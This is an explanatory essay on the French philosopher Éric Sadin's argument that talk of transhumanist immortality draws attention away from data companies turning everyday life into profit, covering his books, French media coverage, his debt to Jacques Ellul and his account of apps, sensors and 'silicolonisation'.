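# Éric Sadin on transhumanism as a distraction from technoliberal power

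## Sadin, transhumanism and the French debate of the 2010s

Éric Sadin (born 1967) is a French writer and philosopher who has published critical books on digital technology since 2009. He argues that talk of enhanced or immortal humans gets undeserved attention while companies that depend on data are turning everyday life into a source of profit.

Sadin objects to the talk of transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, illness and death. He wants people to look instead at what he calls technoliberalism, a stage of capitalism whose aim is to make money from all of life by knowing all of human behaviour. When he was writing, France's newspapers, magazines and best-known essayists had taken up the prospect of very long lives with some enthusiasm. He drew on an older French habit of distrusting technical progress.

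### Sadin's books and his readers

Sadin came to technology from the arts. From 1999 to 2003 he edited éc/artS, a journal on artistic practices and new technologies, according to the Berlin arts centre HKW's *Éric Sadin* (2019), which also lists him as a regular speaker at Sciences Po in Paris. His early work dealt with surveillance. *Tous les articles par Sadin Eric*, the journal Multitudes' page of his articles, lists the elements he saw at work: a sophisticated technical architecture, an unstable geopolitical climate that made data collection strategic, and a marketing science that uses the traces consumers leave to guess what they want. Commercial data collection was thus part of his subject from the start and did not grow out of a quarrel with transhumanists.

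| Year | Title | Subtitle, in English |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | *Surveillance globale* | An investigation into the new forms of control |
| 2011 | *La Société de l'anticipation* | The precognitive web, or the anthropological rupture |
| 2013 | *L'Humanité augmentée* | The digital administration of the world |
| 2015 | *La Vie algorithmique* | A critique of digital reason |
| 2016 | *La Silicolonisation du monde* | The irresistible expansion of digital liberalism |
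| 2018 | *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* | Anatomy of a radical antihumanism |
| 2020 | *L'Ère de l'individu tyran* | The end of a common world |
| 2021 | *Faire sécession* | A politics of ourselves |
| 2023 | *La Vie spectrale* | Thinking the age of the metaverse and generative AI |
| 2025 | *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* | The intellectual and creative turn of artificial intelligence |

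Sadin uses "augmented humanity", the title of his 2013 book, to mean people whose decisions computer systems increasingly guide or take, though the phrase suggests implants and longer lives. A Spanish-language review of the Argentine edition, *La humanidad aumentada*, points out that what is augmented is partly the intelligence of the machines. Sadin coined "silicolonisation" for the worldwide and largely voluntary adoption of Silicon Valley's economic model and outlook. The catalogue summary of *La Silicolonisation du monde* (2016) describes industrialists, universities and think tanks as among the many missionaries of this colonisation, and says that politicians encourage new "valleys" on five continents.

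Sadin is a familiar public voice in France. He has written for Le Monde, Libération and Les Inrockuptibles, as well as the German weekly Die Zeit, according to CCCB Lab's *Éric Sadin*, a short biography from Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture. *Technocritique and its limits*, by the media scholar Thomas Sutherland (2025), cites Henry Jones and Brian Sudlow, who found that French news coverage of Silicon Valley quoted no critic more often than Sadin. In February 2025 he organised a "counter-summit" on AI in Paris while the French government hosted the official one. When his latest book came out later that year, Libération (2025) wrote that some people see him as a prophet of doom and others as an unusually clear-sighted whistle-blower.

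Sadin's publisher L'échappée, which Sutherland describes as anarchist-leaning, claims in its announcement of *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (2025) that each of his books has sold more than 15,000 copies. It also quotes the Argentine daily Clarín, in 2022, on his filling auditoriums in Latin America, and Spain's El Mundo, in 2024, calling him the king of the technocritics. The publisher chose these quotations to promote the book, but Sutherland, who isn't selling it, also finds that Spanish-language authors cite Sadin heavily while scholars writing in English have hardly noticed him. The only substantial English treatment Sutherland knows of is in Mark Hansen's *Feed-Forward* (2015), which discusses Sadin's 2011 book on anticipation. As a result, English-speaking readers tend to know this line of criticism from Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), although El País noted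 in 2022 that Sadin had been writing on the subject for years before Zuboff named it.

### What transhumanists promise, and who they are

In *Malédiction des objets absents*, Gabriel Dorthe (2019) draws on long fieldwork in the French movement to set out two premises of transhumanist reasoning. The first is that nothing suggests the human species has finished evolving, and the second is that humans can now steer that evolution instead of leaving it to Darwinian chance. The tools transhumanists have in mind are nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and the cognitive sciences, which they expect to reinforce one another.

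Transhumanists hope for better health and sharper memory, then new faculties and, at the extreme, an end to ageing and perhaps to death. In *L'avenir du transhumanisme*, the French philosopher Olivier Rey (2019) explains that people changed that much would no longer be human in the ordinary sense. They would be "posthumans", and present-day humanity would be a transitional stage, hence the "trans". Rey also observes that transhumanists promise to improve people as individuals and, on his reading, do not ask what sort of society enhanced people would form.

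Many accounts credit the British biologist Julian Huxley with inventing the word "transhumanism" in 1957, but Rey, following the research of Olivier Dard and Alexandre Moatti, traces it to the French engineer Jean Coutrot in the late 1930s. The organised movement grew up in California. Dorthe describes the Extropy Institute, a circle around Max More with a magazine dating from 1988 and a mailing list from 1991, whose members combined an interest in science fiction and new computers with a strong dislike of the state. The journalist Rémi Sussan, who followed their discussions in the 1990s, says many of them had little money.

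In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which changed its name to Humanity+ in 2008 to gain a less contentious image. It has never been large. In May 2017 it advertised 6,000 members, but that figure included everyone who received its free newsletter. Dorthe reports that when Humanity+ had to count its dues-paying members for an election in the autumn of 2018, it had 146.

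Transhumanism's money and influence lay in California, where the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008. The investor Peter Thiel helped finance it. The university is named after the "technological singularity", the moment when an intelligence greater than ours appears and history stops being predictable. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in a 1993 lecture for NASA and expected the singularity before 2030; Kurzweil has put it at about 2045. Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering in 2012. In September 2013, according to the German association Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, Google announced the California Life Company, or Calico, to work on ageing.

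Rey doubts that such backing proves the funders believe in the promise. He argues that a firm may support a project because it is useful to its business now, even if the project will never succeed. His example is Google, which has allied itself with pharmaceutical companies such as Pfizer, Novartis and Sanofi, to which it brings an extraordinary capacity for collecting data. Although the alliances are facts, the motive is Rey's interpretation. His argument is very close to Sadin's complaint, but he did not take it from Sadin.

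### The French fascination

According to a talk from 2016–2017 published by the Protestant parish EPUdF Auteuil (2023), the first French commentators on transhumanism, in the early 2000s, were suspicious of it and sometimes showed the customary anti-Americanism. Half the movement's vocabulary ("enhancement", "cryonics", "Singularity"), according to the same talk, had no French equivalent. Within a few years editors found that the subject made good headlines. On 5 September 2010 Le Monde ran a piece announcing that eternity could wait no longer. Le Figaro Magazine's cover of 8 January 2011 was about living to 130, thanks to an "incredible revolution" in science. Dorthe, who collected these headlines, was struck by how little they changed over the decade.

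The physician and entrepreneur Laurent Alexandre, known for the slogan "the death of death", generated much of the publicity around transhumanism. According to Dorthe, he gained more media presence within weeks than the French transhumanist association had in years of work. In *La préservation du cerveau humain, objectif ultime de Google*, an article in Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, he also told pharmacists that the internet giants were entering health care to abolish death, and that people might have nanorobots in their brains by 2035.

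The October 2014 issue of *Philosophie magazine* shows what educated general readers were being told about transhumanism. Its editor, Alexandre Lacroix (2014), went to California and filled a long report, *Sauvegardez votre vie (pour l'éternité) !*, with anecdotes. At a French restaurant in San Francisco, he asked people from the circle around Singularity University whether they would accept a USB port in the back of the neck, and a nanotechnology specialist answered that she would do it without hesitation. He also described Kurzweil's regimen of nearly 250 pills a day and quoted him as saying that immortality would be a matter of making regular backups.

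Lacroix also noted that Apple had announced HealthKit, a platform for health data, that June, and that Google had followed two weeks later with Google Fit. He wrote that Europeans had paid little attention, probably because they had not understood that the internet giants had decided to take over the health market. A doctor at the dinner table told him that everyone would soon carry their medical data, compiled and up to date, on their phone. The article gives the health platforms a few paragraphs, while its title, map and opening pages are all about immortality. This emphasis fits Sadin's complaint quite well, although readers who reached those paragraphs did learn about the data.

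The following month Paris hosted TransVision 2014, which The Kurzweil Library's *TransVision 2014* (2014) announced as the first international symposium on transhumanism in France. Its French organisers knew that their compatriots often equated the American movement with extreme economic liberalism, and made social justice the theme. On 22 November James Hughes (2014) published the participants' closing statement, *Technoprogressive Declaration*, which opens by calling the world unacceptably unequal and dangerous. So at least some transhumanists raised the social question that Rey finds missing. In 2015 the telecommunications foundation Fondation Télécom (2015) devoted a report to "augmented man" and the year 2045. In 2016 Primevère, a large ecologist fair, invited a transhumanist to speak. This disgusted the anti-technology collective Pièces et main d'œuvre, whose *Ecologisme et transhumanisme*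 complained that the invitation followed others from Le Monde, Le Nouvel Obs and Politis.

In 2016, the year Sadin published *La Silicolonisation du monde*, the philosopher and former education minister Luc Ferry, a far more established figure, published a rival account, *La révolution transhumaniste*. Ferry (2016) argued that transhumanism was not science fiction. He pointed to a Chinese team that had set out in April 2015 to alter the genomes of 83 human embryos, and to transhumanist research centres around the world that were receiving colossal sums from companies such as Google. Half of the book was about the economy of Uber and Airbnb, which Ferry feared was leading to a venal and deregulated "hyperliberalism", and he wanted both medicine and the market to be regulated. L'Express covered the book under a headline that left out the platform economy and said that living 300 years would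 one day be possible.

Scientists also criticized transhumanism. An opinion piece in CNRS Le Journal's *Transhumanisme* dismissed the transhumanists' predictions as false and described a vast web of economic interests behind the myth. By the later 2010s, the suspicion that talk of immortality served business interests was fairly common in France, and Sadin was one of several people who voiced it.

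All this is evidence about editors, publishers and conference organisers, not about what the French public thought. People may buy a magazine with a headline about living to 130 without believing any of it. But the record does show that transhumanism received attention out of proportion to its size. Dorthe describes about ten years of sustained attention from the media and scholars, for a movement whose main world body had 146 paying members. Most of that attention went to Silicon Valley rather than to those members, and Dorthe notes in passing that critics such as Sadin seldom quote transhumanist authors either.

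### Technocritique and the debt to Ellul

Sadin's approach belongs to technocritique, the French tradition of writing that questions technological progress. The engineer and philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy popularised the word in 1975 as the name of a book series. Historians also apply it to authors as far back as the eighteenth century who share little except their doubts about technological progress. Régis Debray, who did not care for the genre, joked that in these matters the bogeyman lives in Europe and the fairy godmother in America.

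Its central figure is Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), whose *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954) was published in English as *The Technological Society*. Ellul used *la technique* to mean the search for the most efficient method in every field, rather than machines. This search relies on measurement and calculation, with the ends already settled and only the means left to discuss. A factory, a school timetable and a government department can all be examples. Ellul argued that *technique* grows by building on its own results, has the same features everywhere, and removes or converts whatever is spontaneous or unsystematic. In his view, power passes to the technicians because *technique* is subject to no moral or political authority. In a 1977 book, he discussed the computer and warned that people would come to find its encoded version of the world more real than the world they live in.

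Sadin took the title of his 2018 book from Ellul, replacing "technique" with "artificial intelligence". He also adopted Ellul's framework, as Sutherland shows by setting passages side by side. In 2013 Sadin was already writing that computer systems had a new responsibility for "governing beings and things", faster and more "rationally" than people do, and in 2018 he wrote of a "universal technical principle". Sadin and Ellul both see less danger in any single device than in one logic that spreads from sector to sector until it covers everything. This helps explain why Sadin has little patience with debates over a particular implant or life-extending drug, which on Ellul's view address one product of the system rather than the system itself.

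Sadin did not adopt all of Ellul's ideas. Ellul was a Protestant theologian as well as a sociologist, while Sadin's books have no religious side. Ellul also doubted that anyone knows well enough what a human being is to declare some part of it untouchable. Sadin, however, is sure that people have a natural capacity to judge and decide for themselves, and that it needs defending. Academic critics have emphasized that certainty.

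Another difference matters more for the argument about transhumanism. Ellul's *technique* runs by itself, and nobody in particular plans it or profits from it. Sadin also describes a single spreading logic, but he says it has owners, namely the companies of Silicon Valley and the politicians and academics who help them. It makes sense to ask who gains from the public's attention to immortality only if there are such owners.

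## What Sadin says about the promise of enhanced humans

In May 2020 Sadin told an Argentine newspaper that talk of transhumanism was delirious and had not deserved the importance people gave it. His books discuss "augmentation", a "Siliconian philosophy" and radical antihumanism, his label for the view that human beings are defective and that technology should correct or replace their judgement. The word "transhumanism" does not appear in any of the passages that Sutherland quotes from the volumes of 2013 to 2018, or in those in Pizarro Contreras's *La filosofía de la técnica de Éric Sadin* (2021), a study from the University of Chile.

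### Augmentation in *L'Humanité augmentée*

Sadin's guiding image in the 2013 book is HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The image suits his subject because the crew depend on a machine that judges situations for them, even though none of them has an enhanced body.

Sadin argues that people have given up their "decisional independence" to "lines of code" (p. 28 of the French edition). L'Échappée's press sheet for *L'humanité augmentée* (2013) gives the example of automated trading, in which programs buy and sell without human approval. Pizarro Contreras's review of *La humanidad aumentada* gives a more everyday example, a phone app that notifies users when they have done enough exercise for the day.

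Sadin says the transfer happened in stages. It began with the expert systems of the 1990s, programs that apply specialists' rules to particular cases. Sensors and networks then produced a continuously updated digital copy of people and things, and programs learned to correct their own predictions as results came in. The smartphone let people carry all this with them. Sadin contrasts it with the Walkman, which people could leave at home without losing much. By the time the smartphone arrived, so much of life was digital that people could hardly do without it. He thinks people handed over decisions without having to be forced, because they believed in an "endless increase in the quality of life" (p. 73).

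The book's title sounds transhumanist but probably owes more to Google. L'Échappée's press sheet quotes Eric Schmidt, identified there as Google's chief executive, as saying that the company was trying to build "an augmented humanity" with machines that help people do what they do badly on their own. His remark contains the idea Sadin would later attack, that people are not much good at things and need machines to make up for it, but it has nothing to do with implants or long life.

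Pizarro Contreras compares Sadin's augmentation with transhumanist enhancement, which he defines, following Nick Bostrom, as a large increase in some human faculty, such as memory or strength, on the way to a posthuman condition. Sadin also describes a change in human faculties, which he calls "anthrobology", from the Greek for "human", the word "robot" and *logos*. Unlike Bostrom, Sadin treats the change as already under way and withholds judgement on whether it will benefit people. Pizarro Contreras gives the example of a speaker who would normally wonder whether the audience is bored. With a device that read the listeners' faces, the speaker would stop wondering, but the device could be wrong about a listener who is enjoying the talk and doesn't show it.

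Sadin writes that humanity as a whole "free to pursue its own destiny" is giving way to "an organico-synthetic compound" that is no longer fully sovereign (p. 154; Sutherland's reference gives the year as 2014, but the page and the subject match the 2013 book). He mostly describes a mixture of a person's judgements and a program's, in which it becomes hard to say who decided, rather than the cyborg the phrase suggests. On the same page he recalls Michel Foucault's prediction of the "death of Man", the end of a particular modern idea of the human being. In Sadin's version, the systems people built to increase their own capacities are now undoing human supremacy.

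Sadin did keep some of the transhumanist picture. Elsewhere in the book he writes of a coming fusion of organic and artificial bodies (p. 58 of the Spanish edition), and a transhumanist could agree with that sentence. Perhaps this is why La Vie des idées (2018), a French review of books and ideas, listed *L'Humanité augmentée* among the critical philosophical studies of transhumanism, as a book that treats the movement as a digitisation of life. Rubén Biselli's review of *La humanidad aumentada* is more accurate. He says Sadin reads the facts of the present as signs of a mutation and avoids apocalyptic phantoms.

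Sadin was less hostile in 2013 than he later became. He wrote that nobody could be sure whether the new power would improve people's lives. He asked readers to keep a conscious distance from what the systems present as true, but did not ask them to destroy anything.

### A creed in which people are the errors

By 2016 Sadin had come to see the engineers' view of human beings as the central issue. In *La Silicolonisation du monde* he writes that the data-driven society rests on the assumption of "a fundamental human deficiency", which artificial intelligence is supposed to remedy (pp. 29–30). In Silicon Valley's philosophy, he says, people's hesitations, doubts and "errors of judgement" are shortcomings (p. 93). Sadin sees them as part of being free, because a person who could never hesitate would not be choosing.

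This is why Sadin speaks of "radical anti-humanism" (p. 30), even though the companies say they want to help people. An ordinary tool makes up for weak arms or poor eyesight and leaves its owner to decide what to do with it, whereas a technology meant to correct people's supposedly poor judgement makes their decisions for them.

Sadin treats the wish to escape human limits as older than transhumanism. Pizarro Contreras reports that he traces it from the wings of Icarus, the strength of Hercules and Frankenstein's monster to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. In the 2018 book, Sadin gives it a philosophical ancestry, from Pythagoras's belief that number orders everything to Laplace's hope of calculating every state of the world. If the wish is that old, California's immortality enthusiasts are a late and rather minor example of it.

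Sadin is interested in how belief and investment work together in California. In *World Siliconization*, an extract from his 2016 book published in English, he observes that no earlier industrial movement relied so heavily on conjecture and so little on proven results. The industry therefore needs gurus at professional conferences. Their forecasts reassure people who are unsure whether the model is viable, and marginalise sceptics. Sadin calls such futurology "necessary for the legitimation of initiatives". He also proposes, with heavy sarcasm, a new mental illness called "psycho-siliconism", which afflicts both Silicon Valley and those who long to copy it. The extract does not mention transhumanism, and the forecasts he discusses concern the digital economy in general.

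Sadin discussed augmenting the human body in an interview with the Argentine daily Río Negro on 27 June 2017, which IHU Unisinos (2017), the website of a Brazilian university institute, published in Portuguese translation. He said that Silicon Valley's innovation centres on a view of the world rather than a political project. In this view, God left creation unfinished and the world is full of errors, which are human beings. The miracle is that exponential technologies, those whose power keeps multiplying, then make society exponentially better. He added that for ten years people had been hearing a disturbing argument that both reality and the human body are poor and must therefore be augmented.

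He called this a radical antihumanism because it rejects human beings as they are and thinks of society only in terms of optimisation. He also noted that the programme can never finish, because people will always do foolish things and there will always be another fault to correct. This would benefit a company that sells corrections, although Sadin did not say so explicitly. Later in the interview he defined technoliberalism and placed Google among its leaders, but the word "transhumanism" does not appear.

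### The pandemic and the politics of the present

It does occur in Eduardo Febbro's interview with Sadin in Paris, published on 24 May 2020 in Página/12, another Argentine daily. IHU Unisinos (2020) carried a Portuguese translation. The text does not mark who is speaking, and some of its most quotable lines, including one about illness having swallowed transhumanism, read like Febbro's questions. Sadin's words have also been translated at least once, so the general meaning of his answers is more reliable evidence than any single word.

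Most of the conversation is about artificial intelligence, and transhumanism comes up when Febbro turns to the coronavirus. Sadin replies that the virus surprised all the powers even though governments had a planetary system of surveillance and alarm. He says the wish to control information about everything had failed, and that another myth is now breaking, the delirium about transhumanism of recent years. According to Sadin, the digital industries had felt all-powerful for a decade, and people had come to believe that technology entrepreneurs could change the course of life on Earth by themselves. Silicon Valley's transhumanism was supposed to use miraculous technologies to create a superman. Sadin says that technology cannot repair every human defect and that such delirious talk did not deserve so much attention.

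This is a fairly weak argument against transhumanism. Sadin describes a failure of surveillance and early warning, and Kurzweil had predicted the singularity for about 2045. A surprise in 2020 could embarrass people who thought technology already gave us control of the world, but it could not show that nobody will ever slow ageing.

Sadin then explains what transhumanists believe in almost the same words he used in Río Negro, including the idea of an unfinished creation. He now calls this outlook transhumanism, but in 2017 he had attributed it to Silicon Valley. Together, the two interviews are the best evidence that he regards transhumanism and the outlook of Silicon Valley as the same creed.

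Sadin proposes a politics of the present to replace what he calls an unbearable ideology of the future, which has filled all the available space with promises. He thinks people should start from what they can observe, apply principles such as dignity and solidarity, and work out a common future, accepting that it will be uncertain. He contrasts this with a future of fantasies that serves only narrow private interests. So he accepts planning ahead but objects to letting forecasts settle in advance what people are allowed to want.

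Sadin takes the same position in later remarks. An article that IHU Unisinos (2020) carried in August quotes his warning that humanity is giving itself an organ that dispenses with humanity and its right to decide. The organ he means is artificial intelligence, which is outside the body, unlike the new organ a transhumanist might look forward to.

In his 2025 book on generative AI, Sadin's concern shifts from people's decisions to their abilities. In its Spanish edition, *El desierto de nosotros mismos*, Sadin (2026) tells a fable about gifted nightingales who let their talents go once they have instruments that do the work, finding a comfortable corner of the nest always preferable to the tiring use of their gifts. He told Libération that since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, people have had tools that make it almost unnecessary to form their own thoughts and sentences. He calls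 the resulting condition, in which people intervene less and less in the course of things, "anhumanity". This reverses the transhumanist promise, since people with ever more powerful tools end up with weaker faculties.

### What kind of distraction?

Sadin nowhere sets out his complaint step by step. Reconstructed mainly from the interviews of 2017 and 2020, it runs like this:

1. Transhumanists in Silicon Valley promise that technology will repair the defects of human beings.
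2. Technology cannot repair them all.
3. The promise therefore deserves much less attention than it gets.
4. Digital companies, meanwhile, already run systems that steer people's decisions or take them, and they do so for profit.
5. Talk about the promised future leaves people less room to examine those systems.
6. So people should turn from the promised future to the technology now in use.

The first four steps and the conclusion are Sadin's own, but the fifth has to be partly inferred. In a 2020 interview, he said that the ideology of the future had occupied all the space, and that technological ideologies had spread so fast that they made criticism almost impossible. He did not say that people who read about immortality would otherwise have read about data. The closest he came was a remark in the same interview about work rather than immortality. He said that since 2010 there had been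 much discussion of how many jobs artificial intelligence would destroy, and very little of the new management methods it had already brought into companies. The pattern is the same, with a dramatic forecast getting the attention while a present practice goes unnoticed.

Sadin does not call this complaint "distraction" in these interviews, though the word is a convenient label. When he told Libération in 2025 that digital systems give billions of people an easier life and "une distraction continue", he meant entertainment.

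There is little evidence that Sadin thinks transhumanism is a deliberate distraction, with companies promoting talk of immortality to hide what they do with data. He did say that fantasies of the future serve private interests, and he answered yes when Febbro described the myth around artificial intelligence as a skilful construction of liberalism. But a fantasy can serve an interest without having been invented for it, and the exchange with Febbro was not about transhumanism. Other statements count against this reading. In 2016 he described Silicon Valley as deluded, which implies that people there believe their own story rather than use it as a cover. In 2025 he said AI was spreading because of a coalition of technology companies, politicians, organisations that want to cut costs, and the users themselves, and called it childish to point at the "big bad wolves" of tech. The nightingales,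 too, give up their gifts out of love of comfort, not because anyone deceives them.

A weaker claim is that the public and the press have focused on the wrong thing, whether or not the companies intended this. Sadin made this claim in 2020, when he complained that transhumanist talk had received too much importance. It is the only one of these claims that he makes plainly and about transhumanism by name.

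The books of 2016 and 2018 suggest that the promise of better humans is a creed that justifies the data business, rather than a distraction from it. If human judgement is defective, a company that replaces it with software is doing people a favour, and it needs to watch them closely to do the job well. Sutherland objects that Sadin is remarkably willing to take the industry's exaggerated statements at face value. The objection is strongest here, because a company may talk about perfecting humanity and care only about its profits. Sadin could answer that a creed can win over ministers and investors even if the people who preach it don't believe it, but that would bring him closer to calling the promise a smokescreen, which he avoids elsewhere.

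Sadin therefore holds two views that are in tension. He thinks transhumanist talk does not deserve attention, but also that it expresses the beliefs behind the most powerful companies in the world, which would be a good reason to study it. The two views are compatible only if one separates the forecasts from the assumption beneath them. Sadin could then tell people to ignore predictions about the superman and when he will arrive, but still ask them to examine the idea that human beings are faulty equipment. He does not make this distinction himself, and in the 2020 interview he moves from one view to the other within a few lines. Making it would also oblige him to be kinder to some of the journalists, because a reporter who goes to California and asks Kurzweil what is wrong with human beings as they are is investigating the belief that Sadin wants exposed.

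## How data companies make a business of everyday life

In February 2018, when magazines were putting artificial intelligence on their covers every week, Sadin (2018) complained in Página/12 that people were missing the main thing about it. The debate usually weighed better medical diagnosis against the loss of skilled jobs. Hardly anyone mentioned what he found most remarkable, that human beings were submitting to the calculations of their own machines, mostly for the benefit of private interests. He thought the usual worry about privacy missed this too. Data protection stops companies from prying, but people whose data are safe may still let a program decide what they eat or whom they employ. The article does not mention transhumanism, and it is other talk about AI that draws attention away from the subject Sadin thought neglected.

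### From a sensor to a sale

In Sadin's account, pieced together from his books and interviews, the neglected business works in four steps. Sensors record what people do, software interprets the recordings, people accept the interpretation as true, and they then do something that earns money for a company.

Sadin discussed sensors in an interview with Libération on 20 October 2016, part of which a trade union, the Fédération CGT des Sociétés d'Etudes, reprinted in a bulletin. He said that sensors were spreading and would eventually connect every surface, including bodies, homes, vehicles, streets and workplaces. This "envelopment" would produce a complete record of how people behave. Technoliberalism could then extend into every moment of life and establish what he called an "industry of life" that seeks to profit "from the least of our gestures". Much of this was prediction, which is slightly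 awkward for a critic of futurology, though phones and fitness bands were already doing some of the recording.

Nineteenth-century industry made objects, but technoliberalism uses connected objects to industrialise life itself, as the critic Jacques Donguy explains in *Éric Sadin, Softlove* (2018), an article on Sadin's fiction. Sadin sees technoliberalism as a mutation of the older economic liberalism, whose constant search for new markets kept running into limits. According to Negro (2019), in *La silicolonización del mundo*, a review of Sadin's 2016 book, the new version aims to have no limits at all, because any gesture that a device can record may become an opportunity to sell something. Sadin therefore calls the data economy "the integral economy of integral life" (p. 28 of the Spanish edition). A company that sells sleep tracking, for example, earns money from people's sleep.

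In Sadin's history of Silicon Valley, as Pizarro Contreras summarises it, the attacks of 11 September 2001 turned industry towards national security and made Google a leading collector of data. From 2007, the smartphone gave rise to an economy of apps and data. By 2017 Sadin thought companies were after emotions as well. In the Río Negro interview that IHU Unisinos translated, he named Beyond Verbal, an Israeli company whose software offered smartphone users information about the psychology of strangers. He also said that engineers who once worked independently and sold their patents to companies now work inside those companies and build what they order.

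Sadin's argument depends mostly on how people respond to what a system tells them. In an interview with Carmona (2020) for the Argentine magazine Revista Ñ, he distinguished exactness from truth. An exact statement describes how things supposedly are, while a truth, in his sense, also implies that people should act on it. A thermometer that shows 39 degrees is exact, but an app that also tells its owner to cancel the day's meetings has the kind of authority that concerns Sadin. He calls this power "aletheic", from the Greek word for truth, and adds a second power, named after *kairos*, the right moment. Pizarro Contreras illustrates both with YouTube, where a viewer who rejects a suggestion provides the data needed to improve the next one.

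Sadin doesn't measure how often people follow apps' advice, and most drivers have ignored a navigation app at some point. He told El País that people find such apps hard to give up because they trust the apps' judgement (Cortes, 2020). That seems plausible for directions but less so for diets. His objection applies even when the advice is excellent, because someone who follows it all day stops practising judgement, and a company still chooses what the advice is for.

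Sadin's clearest example is the connected mirror. In the May 2020 interview that IHU Unisinos translated, he said that L'Oréal makes mirrors that analyse a person's face and advise them to use one product, consume another or go and rest in the mountains. He gave the example only one sentence, so the details here are a reconstruction. A camera records the face, and software compares it with other faces and classes the skin as, say, tired. The owner takes this as a fact about her skin and not as a sales pitch, perhaps because mirrors have never been used to sell things before. She buys a cream, and L'Oréal makes money. The advice to rest in the mountains is more revealing, since L'Oréal doesn't sell holidays. Once software has classed someone as tired, any business that sells a remedy for tiredness might pay to be recommended to her.

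A transhumanist who disliked wrinkles would want to change the skin, ideally by stopping it from ageing, and if that worked the job would be finished. The connected mirror leaves the face much as it was and is most profitable if its owner keeps using it. It changes how she decides what her face needs, which is augmentation in the sense of Sadin's 2013 book. Both projects assume that the face has a fault for technology to find. Cosmetics companies used that assumption to sell products long before connected mirrors existed.

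### Inciting, imperative, coercive

Sadin distinguishes three degrees of pressure that such systems put on people. He had a version of the scheme by 2018 and repeated it in several interviews in 2020, with slightly different names and examples.

At the inciting degree, software makes suggestions. Sadin traces this to the iPhone and to apps that used a person's location to recommend one place over another. Voice assistants such as Siri followed, and then connected speakers, with which he thinks people have an almost bodily intimacy. Waze, Google's navigation app, also fits here, although he mentions it just before he lists the degrees, as an example of software that appraises a situation far faster than a person could. He also cites a sports-coaching app that recommends a food supplement. It is obvious who profits from the supplement, but Sadin does not explain who profits from a quicker route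 home. The money presumably comes from advertising.

At the imperative degree, which Sadin elsewhere calls prescriptive, the software's result determines the decision. His examples are programs that interview job applicants and pick the best of four or five, and systems that set insurance rates or grant loans. Cortes describes a woman taking a job interview on her phone through the platform Pymetrics. She had to tap the screen when a red dot appeared, sing a melody and recite the alphabet without stumbling, while an animated penguin asked the questions. Soon afterwards she read on her phone that she was not fit for the next round. Sadin admitted that this saves the employer effort, but asked what happens to a candidate who stammers, or who answers slowly because she thinks before she speaks.

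The penguin's result mattered because the woman's prospective employer believed it, whether or not she did. This power differs from the mirror's because the person who accepts the result as true is no longer the person who lives with it. It also has a longer history than Sadin's sequence suggests. Sadin says that we pass from the inciting stage to the imperative one, but lenders were using statistical credit scores decades before smartphones, and using Waze is still voluntary.

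The coercive degree is found in the workplace, where sensors follow employees, assess them continuously and tell them which movements to make. Sadin says that Amazon workers take orders from signals instead of a boss, and that this reduces them to robots of flesh and blood. He thinks this degree deserves far more study and protest than it gets. His complaint about misplaced attention seems most justified here, since a warehouse worker can't uninstall the system.

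The warehouse is also where the phrase "industry of life" fits least well. The company profits from cheaper labour and has nothing to sell to the worker, so the warehouse looks more like an old factory with more precise timekeeping than like the connected mirror. Sadin does connect the two in the introduction to his 2025 book, where he writes that the comfort of app users depends on people they hardly see, among them delivery riders, drivers, warehouse staff and the poorly paid "click workers" of the global South. On this account, the same app can be inciting for one person and coercive for another, as a meal-delivery app would be for its customers and its riders.

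### Colonisation without conquest

In the extract from his 2016 book, Sadin says that silicolonisation differs from historical colonisation because countries want it, an impulse he calls "self-colonizing". Earlier colonisers took territory by force and met with resistance, or with cooperation from people who hoped to gain by it. Advocates of silicolonisation preach the model at TED conferences and elsewhere, and politicians of both left and right then copy it at home by building business parks and start-up incubators.

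His French example is La French Tech, a public label for the country's start-up scene that was meant to rival Silicon Valley. Its logo is a red cockerel, which Sadin thinks looks like it was made with a 1990s graphics program. He wonders whether choosing such a modest bird was an unconscious admission of defeat, and predicts that the American eagle will eat it. He is more serious about Bpifrance, the public investment bank that helps fund the scene. One of its executives, Paul-François Fournier, told Libération in January 2016 that "it is necessary to adapt to whatever Silicon Valley does". Sadin therefore rejects the common excuse that politicians are slow to understand digital technology, because he thinks they understand it well enough to fund it.

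The English translation of the extract gives the bank's budget for start-ups as 600 million euros when the bank was founded in 2012, "increased" to 1.4 million a year in 2016. That would be a cut of more than 99 per cent, so the sentence only makes sense if the second figure is 1.4 billion, which would mean the budget more than doubled in four years.

Spending on that scale shows that the French state wanted start-ups, but not that it had adopted a Californian view of human beings. A government might fund domestic companies to depend less on American ones. Sadin replies that being French makes no difference, because a French data company will also try to run the course of life by algorithm for profit. This is consistent, since he objects to the business model, whoever owns it. But he doesn't compare any countries to support his claim that national differences are superficial. By August 2020,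 in an interview translated by IHU Unisinos, he was naming China alongside the United States as a leader in the race for AI, which is hard to reconcile with his account of everyone importing a model from California.

Sadin is more persuasive about why governments cooperate with data companies. He told Carmona that automated administration needs fewer officials and costs less, and that ministers hope to use it for transport, education and justice. Governments publish public data that private companies can use to organise services. Sadin says that liberal democracies write laws to support the data economy, so he thinks it naive to expect regulation to restrain it. In 2017 he complained that public schools were going digital through direct contracts with companies such as IBM, without any prior study of the effects.

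Sadin says this deprives people of their collective power to deliberate, because the model is introduced quickly and looks inevitable, and of some of their individual power to judge, because the model's influence depends on neutralising it. He attributes much of the importing of the model to governments, so it is surprising that his remedy in the 2016 book is a private one, asking people not to buy certain connected products. Negro objects that this treats citizens as mere consumers, and calls it more of a wish than a political programme.

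### Linguistic capitalism and assistants that buy

Sadin imagined life with a digital assistant before most people had one. The narrator of his 2014 novel *Softlove* is an artificial intelligence. As Donguy describes it, the program accompanies a woman from waking to bedtime, adjusts her lights according to how badly she has slept, points out good commercial offers and secretly falls in love with her. In a 2018 book, Sadin predicted that chatbots and virtual assistants would become "almost exclusive interfaces" between people and systems, and more broadly between people and reality (p. 74 of the French edition). Sutherland thinks this might once have seemed fanciful but is increasingly plausible.

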